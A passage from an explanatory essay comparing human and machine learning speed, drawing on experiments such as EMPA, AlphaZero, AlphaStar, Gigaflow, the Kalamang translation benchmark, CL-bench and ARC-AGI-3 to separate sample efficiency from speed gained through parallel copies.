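| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 minutes |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes |
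| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 minutes |
| All the visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes |

In the last version, people wandered almost at random and died about 40 times, compared with three times in the original. So many gave up that the team more than doubled the pay. The slowest players were probably the most likely to quit, so the 20-minute figure may be too low.

The general assumptions helped people most. Hiding the fact that the screen contained separate objects slowed them more than hiding what the objects were. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants also learn that objects exist well before they learn what particular objects do.

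The team tested a learning program on a smaller game that people finished in about 3,000 actions. The program took about 4 million, roughly 1,300 times as many. Plain blocks, decoys and disguised platforms made no significant difference to the program because it had no prior expectations about the game. It took almost twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the screen.

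Hiding all the object clues slowed people by a factor of 11. If it slowed them by the same factor on the smaller game, they would need about 33,000 actions, and the program would still need 120 times as many. So the visual clues explain about one of the three orders of magnitude between people and the program. The rest may also come from prior knowledge rather than a better learning algorithm, because the players still knew that things fall, that the arrow keys move a character and that games can be won. The program was also weak by today's standards, and the full game was too hard for it.

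Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another game, they missed rewards hidden elsewhere because they walked straight to a princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Building human assumptions into a program

If prior knowledge makes people fast, giving similar knowledge to a program should make it fast too. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with a program called EMPA. They compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games, each with four to six levels. The people saw only coloured blocks, so they couldn't recognise a key or a monster by sight.

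EMPA assumes that a game consists of types of object, that each type moves in a regular way, that objects affect each other only when they touch, and that running out of some type of object wins or loses the game. It looks for the set of rules that best explains what it has seen, using Bayes' theorem:

P(rules | play) ∝ P(play | rules) × P(rules)

EMPA starts by treating all possible sets of rules as equally likely, so its advantage comes from which rules it allows. With ten types of object, there are still more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games. Identifying one takes about 125 bits of information, equivalent to the answers to 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, and a few hundred moves can provide that much.

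The program also explores by planning how to bring together types of object it hasn't yet seen touch. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates possible moves and breaks its goal into smaller ones, such as fetching a key before going to a door.

Tsividis and colleagues measured efficiency as the share of levels completed multiplied by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and more efficient than them on about two thirds. DDQN, a standard learning program without these assumptions, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN needed 250,000 steps to finish two.

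This is strong evidence that the right assumptions can produce human learning speed without any undiscovered learning rule, at least in simple games. But EMPA was given a list of the objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to identify them from the screen. The games were also written in the same language that EMPA uses to describe rules, so the correct rules were always among those it could represent. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the world fits the program's assumptions less closely. More recent work, such as *Tycho* (2026), applies the idea to unfamiliar games by having agents write their world models as programs.

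EMPA also shows that prior knowledge is hard to separate from the learning algorithm. When the team replaced its deliberate exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planning, EMPA failed many games completely, even though it kept its assumptions about objects. People may also learn quickly partly because they know how to investigate something new. EfficientZero improved on MuZero although neither system had prior knowledge, which is further evidence that the learning method matters.

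In both human experiments, people finished simple games, or played them competently, within minutes. EfficientZero V2 matches many human scores by the end of its two hours, but it could be far behind people for the first ten minutes, and a score taken after two hours would not show this.

### Whether imagined play counts as experience

Byrnes objects to calling such programs as sample-efficient as people. He gives the example of AlphaZero, which by his count learned from 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, he would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how it learns.

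Byrnes adds that a person who plays chess in their head or relives yesterday's conversation mostly stops paying attention to the world, so mental practice replaces new experience and can't add thousands of hours to it. He doesn't find it plausible that people run much faster simulations without being aware of them. He accepts that imagined play is useful to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but thinks it has little bearing on a comparison between people and machines.

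But real interaction is often the scarce resource. Wang and colleagues point out that collecting real-world data is slow and expensive, and Hafner and colleagues note that letting a half-trained robot practise can be dangerous. An imagined fall takes a little computing and doesn't risk breaking the robot.

Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. All of EfficientZero V2's information about a game comes from 1.85 hours of real play, and its 410 million imagined moves add no new facts. By the definition of sample efficiency used here, it matches a professional player on many games. But Byrnes is right to count the imagined moves when asking whether it learns as a person does, since nobody could consciously rehearse for 7,600 hours during a two-hour session.

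Errors in a learned model also limit how useful its imagined experience can be, as Feigenbaum and colleagues note. More computing alone won't correct a mistake about something the program has never seen. If EfficientZero V2 never finds the valuable clues in Private Eye, it can't learn what they are worth from imagined games.

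## Learning quickly by the clock through many copies

A program that can play millions of real games in a few hours doesn't need to learn from only a few. Board games allow this because a computer can apply their rules exactly and almost instantly, without the errors of a learned simulator. Programs trained this way have reached expert skill tens to tens of thousands of times faster than people in calendar time, while using over a thousand times as much experience.

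### AlphaZero's four hours of chess

The best-known case is AlphaZero. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and an untrained network, but no human games. The network took in a position and produced a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Before each move, the program ran 800 short simulations, guided by the network. Training then reduced

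(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and v is the forecast. The network's move probabilities before the search are p, and π is the share of the search that went to each move. The first term improves the forecasts, and the second, as in EfficientZero V2, brings p closer to π. The last term keeps the weights θ small.

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. After about four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, when each had a second per move. In a later match of 100 slower games against Stockfish, it won 28 and drew the other 72.

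At a steady rate, AlphaZero would have played about 19 million games in its first four hours. Silver and colleagues give no figure for people, but a talented player who takes ten years to become a grandmaster and plays three one-hour games a day would play about 11,000. On those assumptions, AlphaZero played 1,700 times as many games in 1/22,000 of the time. A person playing 19 million one-hour games around the clock would need more than 2,000 years.

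This comparison is rough. The grandmaster also learned from books, coaches and other people's games, and AlphaZero must have passed human grandmasters well before it passed Stockfish, since chess programs had been improving for two decades after one beat the world champion in 1997.

Most of the speed came from using many machines. A single chip would have taken more than two years to play those 19 million games. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a later program that needed far less hardware. It reached roughly the level of AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go player, with seven graphics processors (GPUs).

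### AlphaStar's 13,300 years of StarCraft

StarCraft II is a harder game to learn, because players command whole armies in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. In 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar was the first AI to reach the top league of a widely popular esport without restrictions on the game. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

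AlphaStar began by imitating people. It trained on 971,000 human games, which at ten minutes each come to about 18.5 years of play. It then played against other versions of itself for 44 days. The LessWrong essay answering Byrnes estimates how much play that involved, using the published details of the training. Twelve learners each received about 25,000 new steps a second, and each step covered an average of 0.369 seconds of game time:

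12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 × 86,400 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹¹ seconds

That is about 13,300 years. The essay contrasts this with the time a person needs to become competitive, which can be well under a year, but that is a lower standard than Grandmaster. The table instead assumes that a person reaches Grandmaster after five years of playing four hours a day, or ten months of play in total.

| | AlphaZero, to pass Stockfish | AlphaStar, to reach Grandmaster |
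|---|---|---|
| Program's self-play | 19 million games | 13,300 years |
| Person's assumed practice | 11,000 games | 10 months |
| Program's experience compared with the person's | 1,700 times | 16,000 times |
| Program's calendar time | 4 hours | 44 days |
| Person's assumed calendar time | 10 years | 5 years |
| Program's speed by the clock | 22,000 times faster | 40 times faster |

If the person needed only one year at the same hours, AlphaStar would be only about eight times faster by the clock. But its disadvantage in experience may be smaller than the table shows, because the 13,300 years were spread over twelve learners. Each trained on about 1,100 years of play, or 1,300 times the person's practice. The human replays also gave AlphaStar a large head start, since they contained 22 times as much play as the person's five years of practice.

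### Driving for 9,500 years in ten days

More recently, researchers at Apple used self-play to teach a network to drive. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes their simulator, Gigaflow, which ran 38,400 small worlds at once on eight GPUs, with up to 150 road users in each. A single network with six million parameters controlled every road user. It earned rewards for reaching destinations and lost them for crashing, leaving its lane or running red lights. The researchers varied these rewards at random, so some simulated drivers were cautious and others reckless.

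The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, equivalent to 9,500 years of continuous driving. The whole run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres. The network trained without any human driving data, yet it beat the previous best systems on three standard tests. In its own simulator, it averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents.

Those 9,500 years are about 900 times the waking life of a 16-year-old, and the network went through them in a period about 600 times shorter than 16 years. But the network used four million times as much experience as the teenager's 20 hours of driving practice, and its training took about eleven times as many hours.

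However, like the networks in Waymo's study, it didn't have to learn to see. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that self-play directly from images is still impractical because networks of the size it requires take too much computing to run and update.

Attempts to match Gigaflow have had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes one attempt, using different software, that fell short of Gigaflow's performance. But in *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) added roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers to real street maps and scored 94.2 on one of Gigaflow's three tests, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. They say that when simulated experience is this easy to produce, developers should try to save computing rather than experience.

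### How copies share what they learn

The clock advantage of all these systems follows from simple arithmetic. If n copies each gather experience s times as fast as a person, and the method needs e times as much experience, the machine finishes

n × s ÷ e

times sooner. AlphaZero's games took an average of 3.7 seconds of one chip's time, about 1,000 times less than an hour-long human game. With 5,000 chips and 1,700 times as many games, it learned about 2,900 times faster than the person did, counting only hours at the board. The person played for just three hours in every 24, which multiplies the advantage by eight and gives the calendar figure, apart from rounding.

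This works only if one learner can use everything the copies experience. In Wu and colleagues' system, each processor runs its own simulated traffic and calculates how the weights should change in light of what happened there. The system then averages these changes:

θ ← θ − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

Each g is the change suggested by one processor's experience, and η sets the step size. Every processor then continues with the same new weights θ. If a simulated car crashes at a roundabout in one world, the crash affects how cars drive in all the other worlds from the next update onwards.

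Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that this gives digital systems a great advantage over people. He compares them to a group of 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so the strength of a synapse in one brain would be no use in another. People instead have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to work out what to change in their own head.

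By a rough calculation, updates to Gigaflow's network carry about 60 million times as many bits per second as speech. Someone speaking 150 words a minute produces about 200 tokens a minute, or 13 bits a second at 4 bits per token. A full set of changes to the network is six million numbers, or 96 million bits at 16 bits each, and the network updates eight times a second. The useful difference must be much smaller, because many of those numbers add almost no new information, while one well-chosen sentence can save a listener weeks of trial and error. Hinton's point still holds for skills such as steering, which people struggle to put into words.

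Sharing also has drawbacks. The copies must keep the same or very similar weights. Developers can average the predictions of separately trained networks, as Kim and colleagues did with their ensembles, but averaging the weights of such networks would usually ruin them. Identical copies also tend to meet the same situations and make the same mistakes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues discarded up to 80% of their network's experience because it was too routine for the network to learn much from. Wu and colleagues added scripted drivers so that the network wouldn't develop habits that work only against itself. AlphaStar used twelve learners, which reduced sharing but made the opponents more varied.

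Pooling experience across copies doesn't improve sample efficiency either. If a thousand copies play one game each, the network usually learns no more than it would from one copy playing a thousand games in turn.

### Paying for a lesson once

Sharing weights also makes it worthwhile to teach a machine very inefficiently. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who must read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent developer. That person would be near retirement before getting far, and could then work on only one project at a time, so nobody would train them. A model can process the same material in parallel, and every copy then has the skill.

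Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model to prepare one kind of legal document. If the model uses the skill in a billion sessions, the training costs ten cents a session, plus the cost of running the model. If only 1,000 clients need the document, the training costs $100,000 per client, and hiring a lawyer is cheaper. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for common tasks. According to the essay answering Byrnes, people will keep an advantage where collecting data, training and running a model would cost more than the wages saved, and the work changes faster than a model can be trained to do it.

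### When each attempt has to wait for the last

Copies save less time when a learner has to see the result of one attempt before it can plan the next. Suppose it learns in k rounds, each with m trials, and every round depends on what the learner found in the one before. If each trial takes time τ and n copies run at once, the total time is

T = k × τ × ⌈m/n⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Adding copies helps until there is one for every trial in a round. After that each round still takes τ, so T can never fall below kτ. Time spent updating the network comes on top.

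Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play the online war game Generals.io by running many games in parallel. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the player whom the game's community considers the best ever by 189 games to 67. The version they entered had trained for 38,000 rounds. In each round, they advanced 2,048 games by 512 turns each, then updated the network.

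A turn lasts half a second when people play, so the program's training amounted to about 630 years of play. Running 2,048 games side by side at normal speed would have cut this to 113 days. Each round would still have lasted 256 seconds, so adding more copies could have shortened the training further only if fewer rounds were then needed. A faster simulator cut the training to a week, at about 16 seconds a round. With random moves, the simulator could have produced the same number of turns on four GPUs in about four minutes, so most of the week must have gone on choosing moves and updating the network.

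Nobody can speed up a laboratory assay, such as a test of how a drug affects living cells, in the same way, because a machine has to wait for the cells just as a person does. If each of AlphaZero's chips played one game at a time, it could play about 3,900 games in four hours. Running 3,900 week-long assays one after another would take 75 years.

Running more assays at once can reduce the number of rounds, but with sharply diminishing returns. Suppose each assay takes a week, and a researcher wants to find the lowest dose that works out of a million possible doses. Testing one dose at a time and halving the remaining range each time takes 20 weeks. A machine that tests 999 evenly spaced doses at once can divide the range by 1,000 each week and finish in two weeks, which is ten times sooner but uses about 100 times as many assays. With a million assays at once it would need one week, and adding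 more copies could not shorten that.

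## Adding a new skill to a trained model and keeping it

AlphaZero and the Atari programs started with no knowledge of the world, so they spent much of their practice learning things a person already knows. A trained language model starts with far more knowledge and should need less experience to learn something new. How much less depends on whether people put the new material in its input, train it further on examples, or let it practise and reward its successes. A model can learn from its input within minutes, sometimes from fewer examples than a person needs, but it keeps nothing once the input is gone. Training has lasting effects, but it usually takes more examples than a person needs and can damage older skills.

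### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang is an Indonesian language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no text on the web. In 2024 Tanzer and colleagues used it to test whether a language model can learn a language from its input. In their benchmark, Machine Translation from One Book, the model reads a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 375 sentences with their translations (the count given in *SIEVE*, 2026), then translates new sentences into and out of Kalamang. The score, chrF, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of letters a translation shares with a correct one.

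The best model Tanzer and colleagues tested scored 44.7 translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 translating from English into Kalamang. A person who learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Within months, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could process the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

A model can translate a new language using very little text. *Cartridges* (2025) describes a shortened version of the book, about 50,000 tokens (37,500 words) long, with an overview chapter, a table of word parts and the full word list. A five-year-old in a talkative home has heard 1,600 times as many words. However, the child learns to speak, while the model only translates and needs the book in its context to do so. The model and the adult learner also both already knew other languages.

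The model may also use the book differently from a person. A grammar contains both explanations, such as the rule that turns *leng*, "village", into *lenget*, "villager", and translated example sentences. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the two and found that nearly all the improvement came from the examples. The difference matters for learning speed because a rule applies to words the learner has never seen, while an example teaches little beyond itself.

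*Speaking of Language* (2026), an overview of this research, calls the results for Kalamang and similar languages "almost usable". Models given a dictionary and a full grammar score between 25 and 55 on a metric closely related to chrF when they translate into English. Training models to use reference books better might help. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) does this with grammars of languages such as Gyeli and Choguita Rarámuri. Each prompt combines dictionary entries, example sentences and an excerpt from a grammar, and some of the test languages have no relatives in the training data. Training, the slow kind of learning, then teaches the model how to learn from a grammar, a general skill it can reuse for any language that has one.

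### Learning from manuals and invented laws

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests kinds of learning from a text other than translation. It uses 500 documents containing knowledge that models couldn't have seen in training. Experts invented a country's legal system, altered scientific definitions, or used material from obscure fields and newly released manuals. A model might have to decide a case under the invented laws, or work out a physical law from experimental data. The documents and their tasks average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest run to 65,000. Without the document, a model solved under 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so prior knowledge was almost no help.

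The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. The models did worst on tasks that required discovering a pattern in data or reasoning about a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of them on average. Many failures happened because the model ignored something in the document.

These scores look worse than they are because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every item in its marking scheme, which has about 17 items on average, according to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page. A model that met each item independently 92% of the time would meet all 17 only about 24% of the time. GPT-5.1 may therefore have learned most of what it needed from a typical document and still missed something. That would be a serious fault in a lawyer's assistant, but it would not mean the model had failed to learn. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and the leading models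 of December 2026 are much stronger.

*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tried twelve existing methods of presenting the document and found limited gains over giving the model everything. The information needed was nearly always there, since 95.5% of about 17,500 requirements for the answers could be traced to the task or its document, and the text stated 72% of them outright.

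Everyday material seems to be at least as hard. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), models had to answer questions about long group chats, personal archives and records of someone's activities. The best of the ten models tested solved 19.3% of the tasks, under similarly detailed marking. A colleague who had taken part in a chat would have a large advantage, since much of its meaning depends on knowing the people.

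### How far one example goes

Psychologists use the number game to test how much a learner infers from a few examples. A player sees one to four numbers from a hidden set and guesses which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it.

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on 255 sets of examples. Shown only the number 15, people thought that nearby numbers and multiples of 5 might belong with it, while o1-mini rarely accepted anything but 15. With two or three examples, o1-mini began to find rules, and with four, its answers matched an ideal reasoner's about as closely as people's did. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B generalised less well than o1-mini.

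The ideal reasoner uses Bayes' theorem, as EMPA did:

P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

Here h is a possible set, P(h) is how plausible it seemed beforehand, |h| is how many numbers it contains and n is the number of examples. The last factor explains why a learner can infer so much from a few examples. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers up to 100. The examples 2 and 8 are therefore (50/6)², or about 69, times more likely if the set is the powers of two than if it is the even numbers. A third example, 32, raises the ratio to about 579.

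o1-mini seems to have gone wrong by ignoring P(h). Its answers best fitted a reasoner that chose the set with the highest value of the formula's last factor, which after a single 15 is the set containing only 15. People's answers fitted a reasoner that considered several sets and weighted them by plausibility. The model's answer isn't exactly wrong, because one number can't settle what the set is, but a learner that won't generalize from its first example will always need at least one more.

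### Choosing what to practise

How quickly a learner picks up a skill also depends on what it chooses to practise. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave models a game that 175 people had already played. Players could brew six potions, each made from two or four ingredients in a fixed order. After some practice, they had 144 turns to choose a potion, try a recipe and see whether it worked. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes. The models received a written record of every earlier turn, so they learned in context.

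| Learner | Correct while learning | Correct at the test | Turns spent repeating the last potion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% |

GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed the same potion repeatedly, which made it look like a faster learner than people before the test. Its median test score was 17%, the score a player would get by knowing exactly one recipe out of six.

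Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through the potions much as people did and learned nearly all the recipes, so a language model can do this. GPT-5 was also running with minimal reasoning, but when Molinaro and colleagues asked it to think step by step, its test score rose only to 32%. A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the game through a web browser as people had and scored 18%.

Nobody told the players that there would be a test, so neither GPT-5 nor the people had a stated reason to learn the other five recipes, but most people explored anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these models do when left to choose than of how fast they can learn. The models all date from 2025 or early 2026. A developer could instruct a model to learn every recipe, but giving such an instruction is harder when nobody knows in advance what will be worth learning.

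### Teaching people and models the same facts

In-context learning and fine-tuning can give very different results with identical material. Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (2025), taught people and models an invented ranking of five famous Americans by their skill at chess. The learners saw eight true-or-false statements about neighbours in the ranking, such as that Lincoln is better than Einstein, each followed by the right answer. People went through the statements 20 times.

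People took about ten rounds to get more than 90% right, and fine-tuned models took 35. The same models took no more than two rounds when they learned in context, with all the earlier statements and answers in their input. But they could look up the answers there, while people had to remember them.

Han and McClelland then asked about every pair in the ranking, in both orders. People averaged 90% correct when the ranking put Einstein above Elvis Presley, as most would expect, and 86% when it didn't. Fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73% in the same two cases. The models had memorised the original statements perfectly, but after learning that Lincoln is better than Einstein, for example, they did no better than chance on whether Einstein is worse than Lincoln.

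Fine-tuning on a sentence that links two names makes the second name more likely after the words that precede it, but may not make the first name more likely when a sentence begins with the second. Researchers call this the reversal curse. In-context learning did better than fine-tuning on the new questions because the model can compare the two names directly when both are in the input, but it still did not do as well as people.

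By the time of the test, 37 of the 54 people whose results counted said they had the full ranking in mind, not just separate facts, and they answered almost every question correctly. The models could match them when Han and McClelland put the ranking in the input, but didn't derive it on their own.

The gap of 3.5 times is tiny compared with the factor of 100,000 in pretraining. It is also imprecise, because it depends on the training settings and because Han and McClelland left out the quarter of participants who never learned the statements well enough. The models, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek 67B, are old. They also trained only on the bare statements, whereas a developer could first have them write out the same facts in many other ways. The failure to generalise matters more than the gap, since a learner that needs separate examples for each direction and each inference will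 need many more examples.

### One bit per attempt

Reinforcement learning needs no worked examples, only a way to check the result. This makes it easy to use but limits how much the model can learn from each attempt. If the checker returns only "success" or "failure", and the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in that answer is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

On average, a success-or-failure result gives the learner at most one bit of information, the amount needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. It gives a full bit only when the success rate is 50%. At a success rate of 1%, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because the learner should already expect to fail.

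Identifying the rules of one of EMPA's simple games took about 125 bits of information. A learner that found out only whether it had won would need at least 125 attempts, even if it had an even chance of winning each time. At a success rate of 1%, it would need about 1,500 attempts. EMPA needed only a few hundred moves because it learned from what happened after each one.

A worked solution gives a model far more information than the result of an attempt. OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 needed about 1.1 bits to encode each token of the company's code, so 1,000 tokens of similar code would give it about 1,100 bits. Much of that information is about wording and layout, which the model may not need, but even a small fraction of it is as much as the model would get from hundreds of attempts. The model's own successful attempt doesn't provide this much information, because the model wrote it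 and learns only that it worked.

The usual training method makes early progress slower still. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each one with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight attempts has only an 8% chance of containing a success, and it takes about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one. At a success rate of 50%, a group of eight nearly always contains a success.

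This helps explain why models attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, compared with a student's one or two attempts in Patel's account. Practice works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies first pay people to show it how. Patel says in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each skill takes at least hundreds of these experts, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. He found job listings for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings.

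Patel's comparison fairly describes how companies train models, but it doesn't show how much data a model needs. He relies on job listings and the size of the industry. He doesn't measure how well a model does with ten experts instead of hundreds, or how long a person takes to reach the same standard. A company selling to millions of customers also wants its model to handle every kind of Word file, which most office workers never learn to do.

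Developers can also get more than one bit of information from an attempt. A marking scheme of 17 yes-or-no items, like those in CL-bench, could provide up to 17 bits if the model learned from each item separately. A teacher's comment can contain even more. When people fail at something, they usually see where it went wrong, and a model that reads an error message can do the same in context. Training on the final result alone discards most of this information.

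### Why the fast method fades and the lasting one overwrites

As a language model reads, it stores a set of numbers for each token, which it can use when processing any later token. This lets the model use a new fact after reading it once, so in-context learning is fast, but it is also temporary because the stored numbers apply only to that input.

Keeping everything in the input indefinitely takes a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 70B stores about 330 kilobytes per token, so a 100,000-token version of the Kalamang book would take up 33 gigabytes for as long as anyone wanted to use it. Longer inputs have helped models with long tasks, but an employee's years of experience would fill even the longest input a model can take.

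Fine-tuning stores what it learns in the weights, where it takes up no extra space. But the same weights also hold everything else the model knows. One training step on a new task changes the loss on an old one by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

where η is the step size and each g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that task rises fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the new task improves the old one. If they point in opposite directions, the old skill gets worse. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning prevents this, because it measures only the loss on the new task. Researchers call the result catastrophic forgetting, and avoiding it is the central problem of continual learning, in which a model keeps adding skills after its main training.

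The standard ways to protect a model's old skills all slow training or limit what the model can learn. Smaller training steps do less damage but take longer. Mixing old examples with the new ones protects the old skills, as it did when Stern and colleagues kept cellular automata in their training text, but the model then has to keep training on material it has already learned. A developer can also freeze the original weights and train a small added set, as Han and McClelland did, which limits the damage but also limits how much the model can learn.

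People seem to avoid much of this forgetting by using two learning systems. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus records new experiences quickly and then replays them to the cortex, which changes slowly and so keeps its older knowledge. A language model's input is somewhat like the hippocampus and its weights are somewhat like the cortex, but after training, nothing normally transfers knowledge from the input to the weights.

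### Keeping notes

The simplest way to make in-context learning last is to have the model write down what it learned and read it again later. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026) did this with about 15 hours of YouTube lessons on chess openings, 48 videos in total. Their system searched each video for questions that the model couldn't answer without help. It then wrote a textbook from the videos, tested the model on those questions with the book available, and rewrote the chapters that hadn't helped. It kept a change only if the model's score improved. To answer a new question, the model looked at the table of contents and read up to three chapters.

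Zhao and colleagues tested four models on 110 questions from videos that the system hadn't seen.

| Model | Without the book | With the book |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.3% | 64.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48.2% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.3% | 54.6% |

GPT-5.2 wrote the book that all four models used, so a model can learn from another model's notes. GPT-5.2 did not improve when it searched the videos' subtitles instead, which suggests that rewriting the material was essential. The book also helped GPT-5.2 play. Three moves from the start of an opening, it had the better position in 69% of games against the same model without the book, though this share fell to 62.5% by the fifth move.

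The researchers still scored higher than the models when they watched the videos and took the test themselves, and they often needed only one good lesson on an opening. This was a very small comparison, and the researchers presumably knew what their own test was for. One advantage of the system is that it can process a video for about 38 cents, or $18 for all 48, and any number of models can then use the book.

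Agents can also take notes on their own work. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tests whether agents learn from experience, Claude Opus 5 completed 42% of the work in its first trial and 48% in its second. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 27% to 40%, but it used more than twice as many tokens the second time, so some of its gain may have come from extra effort. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 28% to 33% with only 4% more tokens, so extra effort probably explains less of its gain. Apart from Sonnet 5's, these gains are modest for a second try. On the hardest of the five levels, Opus 5 went from 20% to 23%, and Terra only from 11.7% to 12.5%.

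### Moving a book into trained numbers

Notes still take up space in the input, and the model has to find the right page each time. Some researchers therefore try to train the contents of a text into the model itself. Training it to predict the text word for word works poorly, for much the same reason that fine-tuning on bare statements did. In *Cartridges*, the model instead writes practice conversations about the text, part by part. The researchers then train a small block of stored numbers, the cartridge, by minimising

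Σ D( P(next token | text, conversation) ‖ P(next token | cartridge, conversation) )

where D measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. With the cartridge loaded, the model learns to respond as it would if the text were in its input. The original weights don't change, so it forgets nothing, and a user can swap one cartridge for another.

Across several tests, cartridges matched ordinary in-context learning while using 38.6 times less memory. For the Kalamang test, the researchers compressed the whole 484,000-token grammar, which was too long for their small Llama model to read at once. With the cartridge, the model scored 11 chrF points higher than when it read only the first 130,000 tokens, and about as well as when it read a selection of the most useful chapters. However, each book needs a separate training run, while in-context learning needs only a single reading. *SIEVE* aims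 to put the Kalamang material into the weights, and begins by dividing it into small units such as single grammar rules, groups of word translations and example sentences.

Other methods do this kind of training while the model reads. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025), Tandon and colleagues built a model that can look back over only a limited stretch of text. As it reads, it takes small training steps on what it has just read, so that some of its weights store information from text it can no longer look up. Its earlier training optimizes the starting weights so that these steps work well. A version with 3 billion parameters used long inputs as well as a standard model did, and ran 2.7 times faster on inputs of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, because its weights keep only a compressed version of what it has read.

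Google's Nested Learning, also from 2025, divides a network into parts that change at different rates. Some change every few tokens and others only after long stretches of text, so the slow parts can protect older knowledge while the fast ones learn something new. McClelland and colleagues proposed a similar division for the brain. Tandon and colleagues' model has no such slow store. It resets to the same starting weights for each new text, so it loses what it learned from the previous one.

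## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

In a game with no instructions, a learner has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and researchers can count how many actions this takes. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to compare people and AI systems this way. In March 2026, the leading models could hardly play its games. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was finishing them in about half as many actions as the median person.

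### Games with no stated rules or goals

The foundation's designers made 135 games. Each appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The screen changes only after a move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning.

The games rely on the kinds of assumption Chollet considers inborn, along with simple physics such as gravity. They contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers wanted random play to solve each level after the tutorial no more than once in 10,000 tries. They also checked that the games differed from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both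 and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

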